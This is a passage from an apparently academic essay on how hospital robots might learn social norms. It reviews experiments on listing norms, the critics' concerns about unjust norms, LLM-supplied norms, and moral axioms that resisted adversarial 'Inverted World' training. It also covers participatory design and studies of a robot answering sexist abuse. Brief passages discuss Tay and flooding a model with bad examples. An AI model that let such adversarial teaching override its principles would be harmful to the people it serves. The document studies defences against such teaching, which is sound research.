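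The game is especially useful for teaching prohibitions, because a robot learns little about them by watching people. In the game, it can propose a terrible action without causing harm. Malle and colleagues planned to begin with text and move on to virtual reality, where teachers could walk around a simulated ward and see the robot act.

In the last stage, the designers repeat the cycle and add abilities, such as recognising a context from photographs and then from video. Once the robot obeys the norms reliably and people trust it, they put a physical version on the ward, where it continues to update its norms. The worry that Rolf and colleagues raised about vetting applies here, because the robot may learn a good deal after it passes the evaluation.

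### What people think of in sixty seconds

Malle and colleagues ran two experiments on the first stage. In the first, 80 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each saw four of eight pictures, one at a time. The pictures showed scenes such as a library, a beach, a boardroom and a cave. For each picture, participants had up to a minute to type either things one is "supposed to do here" or things one is "not allowed to do here". Two assistants then grouped answers that meant the same thing.

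People listed an average of 3.7 to 7.4 norms per picture, with fewer prohibitions than prescriptions. On average across the eight pictures, 77% of participants listed the most popular prescription. Agreement fell quickly after that, and fewer than a quarter listed the tenth most popular norm.

More strikingly, the pictures shared few prescriptions. Malle and colleagues took the ten leading prescriptions for each picture, 80 in all, and found that 70 of them (87.5%) appeared for only one picture. For prohibitions, the figure was 37 out of 80. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, published a year earlier, reports that 95% of prescriptions were specific to their context, so the exact figure probably depends on what one counts.

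In the second experiment, 100 participants looked at pictures of four contexts. They pressed a key to say whether each of 14 actions was required there or, in the other condition, whether it was forbidden. Half the actions came from the leading norms for that context and half from other contexts. More than 90% recognised a prescription that belonged to the context, in about 1.1 seconds. Participants took longer to judge prohibitions and distinguished less clearly between those that belonged to the context and those that didn't.

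These experiments support the claim that a narrow task keeps the number of norms small. A robot that works in four places can do without almost everything people know about other places, and it most needs the norms that people think of first. The experiments also suggest that designers should take more care with prohibitions, which people recall less readily and which seem to apply in more places.

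These results don't show that a norm with a narrow context is harmless, or even that it applies in only one place. In the second experiment, people accepted about half of the prescriptions that came from other contexts. Someone who looks at a picture of a library may not think of typing "wait your turn", but would probably agree with it if asked. The 87.5% therefore measures only what comes to mind in a given place, not everything people would demand there. Even a norm that applies in only one place can depend on arrangements elsewhere. For example, families expect daughters to help at mealtimes on the ward partly because of who does the caring at home.

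Free listing also tends to miss habits that people take for granted, which matters to the critics. People with a minute to type will list the norms they notice. If the nurses made such a list, few would write "put questions to the companion", so the unjust norm might never enter the starting norm base. But unless somebody listed the opposite norm, the cell for asking patients directly would stay empty too. The robot would then choose on other grounds, such as speed, and could end up asking the companion without having learned the habit from anyone.

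Both experiments concern identifying norms. Malle and colleagues had not yet tested the whole system in 2020. A full test would have to show at least that people on a real ward judge the robot's behaviour to be better after the game than before it, and that they still do after months of updating. To answer the critics, it would also have to report patients' judgements separately from those of staff.

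### Four small rules

The premises do better with some ordinary rules than with others.

Queueing is a favourable case. The robot collects lunches from the staff canteen and has to know whether people there stand in line, take a ticket or let the doctor on call go first. If it gets this wrong, someone will tell it within seconds. First come, first served favours people who come early, but everyone can be early on some days. The robot may still follow the rule too literally. If it is collecting twelve lunches and a man on crutches comes up behind it with a sandwich, a considerate person in its place would let him go first. Arnold and Scheutz (2023) call this the "spirit of a norm", and argue that a machine that merely fits its behaviour to data will miss it. This is a useful warning because Scheutz is one of the main defenders of norm learning.

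Keeping quiet at night is nearly as favourable a case for learning. Wards differ in when they dim the lights and whether they tolerate talk at the nurses' desk. The robot's mistakes disturb people who are awake and close by. The rule disadvantages patients who are hard of hearing, because they can't follow a robot that whispers. But they can ask it to speak up, and Malle and colleagues' method allows for a new variant of the context in which a louder voice is right.

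Personal distance causes more trouble, because an engineer who took it from footage might copy the extra inches that New Yorkers kept from Black men. The limit on contexts helps a little, because designers can list the features that may change the distance, such as a narrow corridor or a drip stand, and leave out race. But a difference between places could still bring race in, as at the two crossings in the invented town. Correction helps less than one would hope, because a man given four extra inches can't see how much room the robot gives others. Nobody at the bedside will notice the mistake, so somebody has to look for it by comparing records.

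When a patient comes with a relative, the robot has to know whom to address. One patient has dementia and wants her husband to answer, and another speaks only Portuguese and relies on her son. A robot without this local knowledge would distress people. But the ward's general habit about whom to address fails the third premise, because the patient and the nurse have different interests in it. It also does badly on the fourth, because most corrections will come from staff, who are on the ward all day and save time by the habit, while patients leave after a week.

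The first two rules are safe because the people who lose by a mistake notice it at once and can say so. Their small size can't be the reason, since all four rules are small. For each entry in the norm base, a designer could ask who would lose if it were wrong, and whether that person would know.

### One rule in four hundred hospitals

Critics can accept learned norms for corridors and queues and still object to the general strategy. Steinert and Coggins complain that many researchers in robotics and machine ethics seem to assume that norms represent good behaviour, which robots should learn for everyone's benefit. They list paternalism among the problems. A minor example would be a robot that had learned that patients ought to finish their lunch and reminded an old man of this every day. Olson objects that the ideals of a purely bottom-up learner will change with fashion, though this objection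 has less force against a hybrid system.

The critics' most serious reply is that even a small task is part of a larger social structure. The linen robot doesn't influence who can afford to visit, who provides care at home or how many nurses the hospital employs, but these things shape the norms it learns, and its own small acts add to them. In Young's account of Sandy's search for a flat, almost all the acts are small and within accepted rules. Narrowing the task further doesn't answer this objection. Defenders can reply that a human porter's acts are part of the same structure, and hospitals still teach new porters the ward's norms.

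A company can, however, make thousands of copies of a robot. Suppose it supplies one robot to each of 400 hospitals, and each robot has 20 conversations a day with accompanied patients in wheelchairs. If all the robots follow the rule of asking the companion instead of the patient, they will do so 8,000 times a day, which is more than any one porter could.

This objection applies more strongly to a rule the company installs in every robot than to one each robot learns for itself. If 60% of the hospitals have the habit and every robot learns from its own hospital, the number of such conversations falls to 4,800, and patients in the other 160 hospitals are spared. A uniform rule could produce either 8,000 or none, depending on what the company chose, so local learning is better than the worst uniform rule but worse than the best one.

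A bad norm is also easier to correct under a uniform rule, because a campaigner has to persuade only one company, and one update changes every robot. Under local learning, she would have to persuade 240 hospitals. Many companies would probably mix the two, since surveying every ward is expensive, by preparing one starting norm base and letting each hospital adjust it. The shared norms would then deserve the closest attention, because any error in them would persist in every hospital where nobody thought to correct it.

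### When a general model supplies the norms

Companies might not survey anyone. Scheutz told Tufts Now that they are exploring how to use large language models such as ChatGPT to generate the sequences of actions that direct a robot, so that people would no longer have to write the instructions. Such a model already contains a lot of information about how people behave in hospitals. An engineer could connect it to the robot's camera, ask it what would be appropriate, and skip the interviews, the norm base and the game.

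All four limits would then weaken. The community would be whoever wrote the text or appeared in the pictures, possibly including novelists and the makers of hospital dramas. The model would have learned how nurses, surgeons, visitors and patients behave, but very little about robots that carry linen. It could give an answer in any context, so nothing would show the engineer when the robot had entered one the hospital had not prepared it for. Unless someone restricted its actions, it could also propose any action it could describe.

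A general model would also be harder to correct. A nurse can change an entry with a force of +0.4 in the linen robot, and everyone can see what she did. If she tells a general model to speak to patients directly, it may do so only for the rest of the conversation, only in that room, or only with patients who resemble the one she mentioned. She would have to test it again in many situations to find out.

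Tests of general models mostly don't measure how well a model learns local norms. EgoNormia, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether a model can choose the most appropriate action, and the reason for it, after being shown a first-person video. Models from early 2025 did far worse on it than people did, though later ones may have closed much of the gap. But even a perfect score would show only that a model's answers match the benchmark's for videos from many places, not that it could identify which side of the corridor a particular hospital ward keeps clear. A test of bounded norm learning would put a robot in wards with different customs and check whether it followed the right ones in each.

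A general model might still treat some patients better than the ward does. It has probably been trained on advice about how to speak to people in wheelchairs, and might direct its questions to the patient from the first day. The hospital would have reason to welcome this, but the robot would no longer be learning local norms, and the hospital couldn't defend its other habits by saying that they came from the ward. The same model might also have learned the prejudices that Azeem and colleagues found when they asked language models to rate people's trustworthiness.

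Hospitals could use general models and keep most of the bound. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* said in 2019 that machines couldn't yet recognise the relations that define a context, such as which person in which role is doing what. Models that combine vision and language have made this much easier. A hospital could use one to recognise that a doctor is examining the patient, and the robot could then look up what to do in a list that people on the ward had approved. A model could also draft the first list, as long as staff and patients checked it line by line. They would have to read it with some suspicion, because a fluent list of sensible norms is easy to approve, and its omissions are as hard to notice as they were for the people who had sixty seconds to type.

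## Adding moral limits and the voices of those affected

Staff and patients who check a robot's norms line by line will remove a bad one only if they recognize it as bad. If nearly everyone on the ward thinks daughters should stay to help at mealtimes, they will leave that norm in. Researchers who accept this part of the critics' case have suggested two remedies. One is to add *moral guard rails*, fixed moral principles that learned norms may not override. The other is to let the people affected by the norms help design the robot.

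### Right only by luck

Olson (2022) argues in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* that a machine that learns its norms only from data can be right only by luck. His main example is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users. Within 15 hours, it had both called feminism a "cult" and said it loved feminism. With kinder users it would have posted kinder things, but it would have had no better grounds for them. Philosophers call this *epistemic luck*, where someone holds a true belief but would have believed the opposite just as readily if other people had told her so.

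Suppose a company puts the same robot on two hospital wards, where it learns from the nurses. On one ward the nurses speak directly to patients in wheelchairs, and on the other they speak to the patients' companions instead. After a month, the first robot treats patients well and the second doesn't. Since both run the same program, the nurses deserve the credit for the first robot's behavior.

Olson thinks this kind of luck matters for morality but not for convention. The only reason to wear a suit to a meeting is that other people expect it, so a machine that learns the rule from other people hasn't missed anything. The rule against hurting people has a justification that doesn't depend on what anyone expects. A machine needs a way to tell moral norms from conventions, which Olson calls the *norm grounding problem*. Given a norm N₁ learned only from evidence, the machine must find a justification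 that connects it to a moral first principle M₁, or to another norm N₂ that it has already justified. The linen robot could connect "stop if a patient is leaning on the trolley" to a principle against harm. It would find no such connection for "say good morning before giving a message", and could keep that as a convention.

A learned norm that conflicts with a principle is still useful evidence. If a Twitter user posts that people should hate Jews, the machine can treat the post as evidence that some people hold this view, but not as a reason to adopt it.

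The business ethicists Tae Wan Kim and Thomas Donaldson and the operations researcher John Hooker argue that anyone who derives values from observation alone commits the naturalistic fallacy, which is to infer what ought to be from what is. If 66% of a company's employees want visitors to uncover their faces, it doesn't follow that the robot ought to ask them to. That conclusion needs another premise, such as "the robot ought to do what most employees want", and a further survey would only show how many people accept that premise. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson would still use observation to answer the factual questions that arise in applying ethical principles. For example, to apply a principle of respecting people's choices, a hospital may need to know whether an old man has agreed to daily reminders about his lunch, and it can ask him.

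Defenders of norm learning could accept all this and reply that the hospital supplies the missing premise when it decides that its robot should follow the ward's norms. The inference is then valid, but the hospital has to defend the premise.

### Training a machine on the wrong answers

Olson's test for luck comes from developmental psychology. Psychologists such as Elliot Turiel asked children whether an act would be all right if someone in authority allowed it, or if it happened in another place. Even young children tended to distinguish moral rules from conventions. They judged hitting someone to be wrong whoever allowed it, but their judgments about conventions depended more on what the authority said.

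For a machine, Olson replaces the question with retraining. The researcher first trains the machine on ordinary judgements, then on a second set that reverses every judgement and adds invented exceptions, such as that one may harm people in a coffee shop. When the researcher asks the original questions again, the machine should reverse its answers about conventions but keep its answers about morality. Olson also wants the machine to be able to answer "uncertain" and to show how it reached each judgement.

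He rejects the simpler plan of training a statistical model on carefully chosen good examples and then letting it learn from the public. Someone could easily feed the model millions of bad examples, a number that would take several lifetimes to show a person, and these might undo the effect of the good ones.

The test measures how firmly a machine holds its moral judgements, not whether they are correct. If an office installed "women should serve the coffee" as a moral principle, its robot would keep the rule through any amount of retraining. The examiner needs an answer key that lists the rule as a convention or an injustice to mark this as a failure. Such keys can be controversial. Olson gives a boy entering a girls' bathroom as an example of breaking a mere convention, but many people would defend that rule on grounds of privacy or safety.

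### The Inverted World

Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, ran a version of this test on two programs. Both could learn norms from evidence, but only one had moral principles, which they called axioms. Four axioms prohibited harming an agent, being unfair, hindering someone's freedom and hindering access to resources, and the fifth was a duty to help.

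Each program combined the evidence for a norm into a range. The low end was how strongly the evidence supported the norm, and the high end was how far the evidence left it possible. If the midpoint reached 0.9, the program accepted the norm. The program with axioms then checked whether an axiom settled the matter, and if so ignored what it had learned.

If someone tells the system that kicking dogs is good, it searches a large database of everyday facts and finds that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent harms it. Since harming an agent is impermissible, kicking a dog must be too, however many people say otherwise. In general, if doing x implies doing y, and y is impermissible, then x is impermissible.

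Olson and Forbus took 133 descriptions of rule-breaking from psychological studies and reversed the judgement on each. In the resulting "Inverted World", people are obliged to hit one another, eat with their fingers and talk back to their teachers. Olson and Forbus trained both programs in this world and tested them on the 109 descriptions that remained after duplicates were removed. To answer correctly, a program had to reject the Inverted World's morality but accept its conventions.

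| Type of case | Correct without axioms | Correct with axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral cases that rest on a prohibition (27) | 0 | 27 |
| Moral cases that rest on the duty to help (7) | 0 | 1 |
| Conventions (75) | 75 | 74 |

Overall, the program with axioms got 28 of the 34 moral cases right (82%). This is good evidence that axioms can block bad teaching without stopping a machine from learning harmless customs, but much weaker evidence of how often they would succeed outside the experiment. When the psychological studies disagreed about whether a case was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus chose the label that fitted their axioms, and when the database lacked a concept that an axiom needed, they added it by hand. A robot on a ward would meet many situations that nobody had labelled or prepared for.

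The six failures matter more than their number suggests, because they come from a difference between prohibitions and duties. A prohibition applies to every way of doing the forbidden thing, so a ban on harm covers kicking, biting and poisoning. But someone with a duty to help others needn't share her sandwich, because she could help in some other way. Sharing implies helping, so a duty to share would imply a duty to help, but a duty to help doesn't imply a duty to share. The program therefore couldn't reject the teaching that one should not help an injured person. Olson and Forbus suggest replacing the general duty with specific ones, such as donating once a year, or having the program work out what happens to people whom nobody helps.

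Many of the injustices that critics describe are failures to act. The nurse doesn't speak to the patient in the wheelchair, the driver doesn't stop, and nobody answers the bell for ten minutes. The axioms were weakest on these cases. A designer could redescribe the nurse's conduct as a forbidden act, "excluding a patient from her own care", but the designer would first have to notice the problem and then add the description to the database.

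### Who decides what counts as harm

Olson himself raises this difficulty when he asks what counts as harming someone. He answers by separating facts from evaluations. A machine may learn from the world that hitting people with a bat injures them, but it shouldn't learn whether injuring them is wrong that way. Olson and Forbus add that an axiom's meaning changes as the machine gains and revises other concepts.

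The objection is that people also learn what counts as harm from their society. On the ward, the database might classify "put questions to the companion" as a way to spare a tired patient. A duty to help would then support the nurses' habit. The database would have recorded the unjust norm as a fact about what helps patients, so nobody would need to override a principle to act on it.

Something similar may explain the one convention that the program with axioms got wrong. It rejected the norm that pupils should talk back to their teachers because the database linked talking back to harm. A pupil who contradicts her teacher may annoy him, but whether she harms him depends largely on how much deference one thinks she owes him.

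Another example comes from the anthropologist Richard Shweder, who described a Brahman's belief that eating chicken after a funeral harms the dead person's soul. Olson and Forbus want their machine to reject the moral prohibition on eating the chicken, though it may adopt the prohibition as a convention. Most people who agree probably do so because they don't believe eating chicken affects the soul. The Brahman could accept the axiom against harm and disagree only about the facts. Whoever enters the facts into the database therefore has a good deal of moral influence, even if everyone accepts the same axioms.

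Axioms can also conflict. A surgeon has to cut a patient to cure him, so the same act is both a duty and a harm. Olson and Forbus welcome such contradictions because they reveal dilemmas that someone can then resolve, for instance by comparing degrees of harm. This is sensible for a program that answers questions, but a surgical robot has to act before anyone has resolved the dilemma.

Even a correct rule can mislead a machine that applies it rigidly. Under a strict ban on hindering people's freedom, a robot would hold the door to the stairs open for a confused patient at three in the morning. A nurse would close it, because she understands what the rule is for. Arnold and Scheutz doubt that data alone can capture the spirit of a norm, and they think rigid interpretation often misses it too. They recommend combining data with common-sense reasoning. But a machine's common sense about patients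 and stairs will also come from people, so the worry about where its facts come from remains.

Olson also concedes that a critic can say a machine holds its axioms only because its makers told it to, just as it holds its other norms because other people told it to. He compares this to the theory that an act is right because God commands it, with the engineers in the place of God. On this view, installing axioms merely gives a higher status to whoever encodes them. Olson takes the objection seriously and replies that the axioms should be very abstract, so that they depend less on the outlook of one society.

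This helps, but a rule that almost everyone accepts, such as "Do not harm people", doesn't answer the ward's question. "Put your questions to the patient" does, but somebody had to choose that rule over others. The more abstract an axiom is, the more its effect depends on the facts and definitions used to apply it, which the critics have most reason to distrust.

Olson's doctoral dissertation, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025), develops the approach further. One part of the system infers what a population believes from what its members say, allowing for ambiguous statements and unreliable speakers. A separate part decides which of those beliefs the machine can safely adopt. The dissertation defines morality as objective norms that may not exist in the minds or behaviour of any population. Many critics of unjust norms could accept that definition, since it allows a whole society to be wrong,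 but they would still want to know how the engineers found out what the objective norms are. Rawls's two-way method, which Jiang and colleagues took as a model for Delphi, at least allows people to correct a mistaken principle using their judgements about particular cases. A fixed axiom can be corrected in this way only if its designers are willing to reopen it.

### Asking the people concerned

If too much depends on who encodes the principles and facts, one response is to involve more people. In *participatory design*, or co-design, the people who will use a machine or live with it help decide what it does. The philosophers who imagined the robot receptionist recommend co-design that includes marginalised groups. They also suggest focus groups in which people can say whether they endorse a norm or follow it because they think others expect them to.

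Participation could help nurses who whisper at night only because each thinks the others mind noise, though they might be more candid in private. For norms that burden patients, the main advantage of participation is that patients notice things the staff miss, as standpoint theory would predict.

Feminist human-robot interaction applies similar ideas to research itself. In *Feminist Human-Robot Interaction*, Winkle, McMillan and colleagues (2023) offer questions for researchers to ask themselves throughout a project, so that they pay more attention to power and to individuals' goals and values. They deliberately avoid a fixed definition of the approach. In *From Actuators to Action*, Zhu, Kerr and colleagues (2026) draw on this approach, among other frameworks, to propose robotics courses centred on social justice. Questions leave more for the people involved to decide than axioms do, but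 give less protection against researchers who answer them badly.

### Robots that answer sexist abuse

Some feminist roboticists have tested robots that deliberately break an unjust norm. They were responding to UNESCO's report *I'd Blush if I Could*, which criticised female-voiced digital assistants for being docile and too tolerant of sexual insults. A robot that learned how people expect women to behave might learn the same tolerance. In earlier research, people found it more acceptable for a male robot to refuse a command than for a female one.

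Winkle, Melsión and colleagues (2021) showed videos to 311 pupils aged 10 to 15 from a school in Sweden for *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour*. In each video, a robot head called Sara, with a woman's face and voice, encourages two young people to study robotics at a Swedish university. She says she would especially like to work with girls because the future is "too important to be left to men". The young man then insults her. In the version for older pupils, he adds that girls should be in the kitchen.

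Sara gave one of three replies. In the control version, she refused to respond, using words that Apple's assistant Siri also used at the time. In the second, she argued that teams of men and women make better robots. In the third, she called him an idiot (or stupid, for the younger pupils) and said she wouldn't want to work with him anyway.

Girls found Sara most credible when she gave a reason and least credible when she refused to respond. Boys' ratings of her credibility didn't differ significantly between the replies. Among boys who heard the reason, average agreement that girls find computer science harder fell from 1.66 to 1.41 on a scale from 0 to 4. Among girls who heard the insult, agreement that it is important to encourage girls to study the subject rose from 2.57 to 2.89, but their own interest in learning about robotics fell from 2.42 to 2.00.

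The drop in the boys' bias is weak evidence, although it is the result that critics of unjust norms would most like to see. The study compared 41 boys before and after one video, but didn't test whether they changed more than boys who heard another reply. This was also one of at least 24 such comparisons, since the study asked four questions before and after the video in six groups. About one of those comparisons would likely look significant by chance.

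A later study strengthens the result on credibility and weakens the one on bias. In *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*, Winkle, Jackson and colleagues repeated the experiment with adults at universities in the United States (66 people), Sweden (82) and Japan (77). Participants again found Sara more credible when she gave a reason than when she refused to respond, and the researchers found no sign that this depended on gender or country. The data were about eight times as likely if the two replies differed in credibility as if they didn't. The evidence on the insult was inconclusive. None of the replies changed participants' views about girls and computer science by more than a trivial amount. Winkle and colleagues suggest that adults may change their minds more slowly than children, and that lasting change would probably need repeated contact with the robot.

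Participants also chose the best kind of reply from a list that did not include giving a reason. In every country, the most popular choice was to show sympathy for the student without apologising. No woman in Sweden or the United States chose a sympathetic apology, but about 24% of the women in Japan did. Culture may not explain the whole difference, because the groups also differed in their fields of study and the Japanese participants watched subtitled videos with Western-looking actors. Still, a designer would have been wrong to assume that women everywhere wanted the same reply.

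Together, the studies show that a robot can break a norm of feminine politeness without losing credibility, at least in a short video. This is some evidence against the fear that machines with progressive norms will provoke a backlash, though the reaction may depend on how they break the norm. The studies provide less evidence about norm learning, because researchers wrote Sara's replies and the robot learned nothing.

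The Swedish study also illustrates why designers should involve the people affected. Teachers and school staff helped to make the young man's insults realistic and checked that Sara's replies suited the pupils' ages, but the pupils had no part in writing either. Winkle and colleagues say the girls may have reacted to the insult as they did because it struck them as a bad example of men writing women, although women led the team that wrote it. The girls also disagreed with one another. Those who commented in Swedish were more likely to find the insult too strong, while those who commented in English, who presumably had international backgrounds, tended to approve of it. Winkle and colleagues planned workshops in which pupils would design a feminist robot themselves.

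### Consultation without power

Critics worry that an organisation can ask people for their views and then do what it had already planned. Even giving those people a vote may not help them much. Suppose a hospital sets up a committee of ten staff and two patients who use wheelchairs, and a new norm needs seven of the twelve votes. The patients propose that the robot should always put its questions to the patient. Their votes decide the outcome only if exactly five or six staff agree with them, because the proposal fails with less staff support and passes without the patients' votes if seven or more staff agree.

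If each member of staff independently has a 20% chance of agreeing, the probability that exactly five or six agree is about 3%. If the chance is 50%, the probability rises to 45%. The patients' votes therefore matter most when the staff are already divided, and least against a norm that nearly all the staff support. The patients might also persuade some of the staff before the vote, which may be the best reason to include them, but only if the staff are willing to listen.

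Weak participation can also make an unjust norm harder to challenge, because the hospital can tell anyone who complains that it consulted patients. A patient who spent three afternoons on the committee and lost every vote might reasonably feel that the hospital had used her.

The hospital could give patients more power by letting them veto any norm whose context mentions their group. This would give them a check on the staff, which people under domination lack. But somebody must decide which groups get a veto, as with equal weighting at the company. A veto also only removes norms, and without a rule about whom to ask, the robot may still choose to ask the companion because that is quicker. So patients also need the power to add some norms to the list, and enough time and money to do the work.

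The two repairs can offset some of each other's weaknesses. Patients can tell the designers that being talked past is a harm, which the database might otherwise leave out, and a fixed principle can protect patients when they are outvoted. Someone still has to decide which reports of harm to enter and which principles to make fixed, so the hospital should name that person and let patients appeal the decisions.

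### Four cases compared

The table compares plain descriptive learning and the two repairs in four cases. Its entries are inferred from the arguments and results above, not from a test of three such robots. They are based on the assumptions that the descriptive learner adopts whatever most people in its community do or endorse, that the guard rails are Olson and Forbus's five axioms, and that participants get a vote but no veto unless the entry mentions one.

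| Case (entries reasoned, not measured) | Plain descriptive learning | Guard rails | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open slur | Fails where people use the slur freely, because the robot learns it as normal speech. | Works well, because an insult is a fairly clear harm and the axioms blocked bad teaching in all 27 cases that rested on a prohibition. | Works if the people insulted take part, because they recognise new slurs that a database may lack. |
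| Unequal yielding to pedestrians | Mixed. Drivers' stated rule is equal, but a car that learns from their behaviour copies the difference. | Weak. An axiom forbids unfairness, but one failure to stop looks innocent, and somebody has to compare many. | Mixed. Black residents of Portland reported the problem, but no pedestrian can see how often cars stop for others. |
| A feminine voice for service robots | Fails, because the robot adopts the voice that people say sounds right. | Weak. The voice harms no particular person, so the axioms may not apply to it. | Mixed. Discussion may lead people to question their preference, but they may also decide to keep it. |
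| A face-covering rule | Fails the woman in a niqab if the company accepts 66% support as enough. | Unclear. Turning her away hinders her freedom, but whether a polite request does depends on the definition. | Weak with votes alone, because the minority loses again. Stronger if women who wear a niqab can veto the rule or claim an exemption. |
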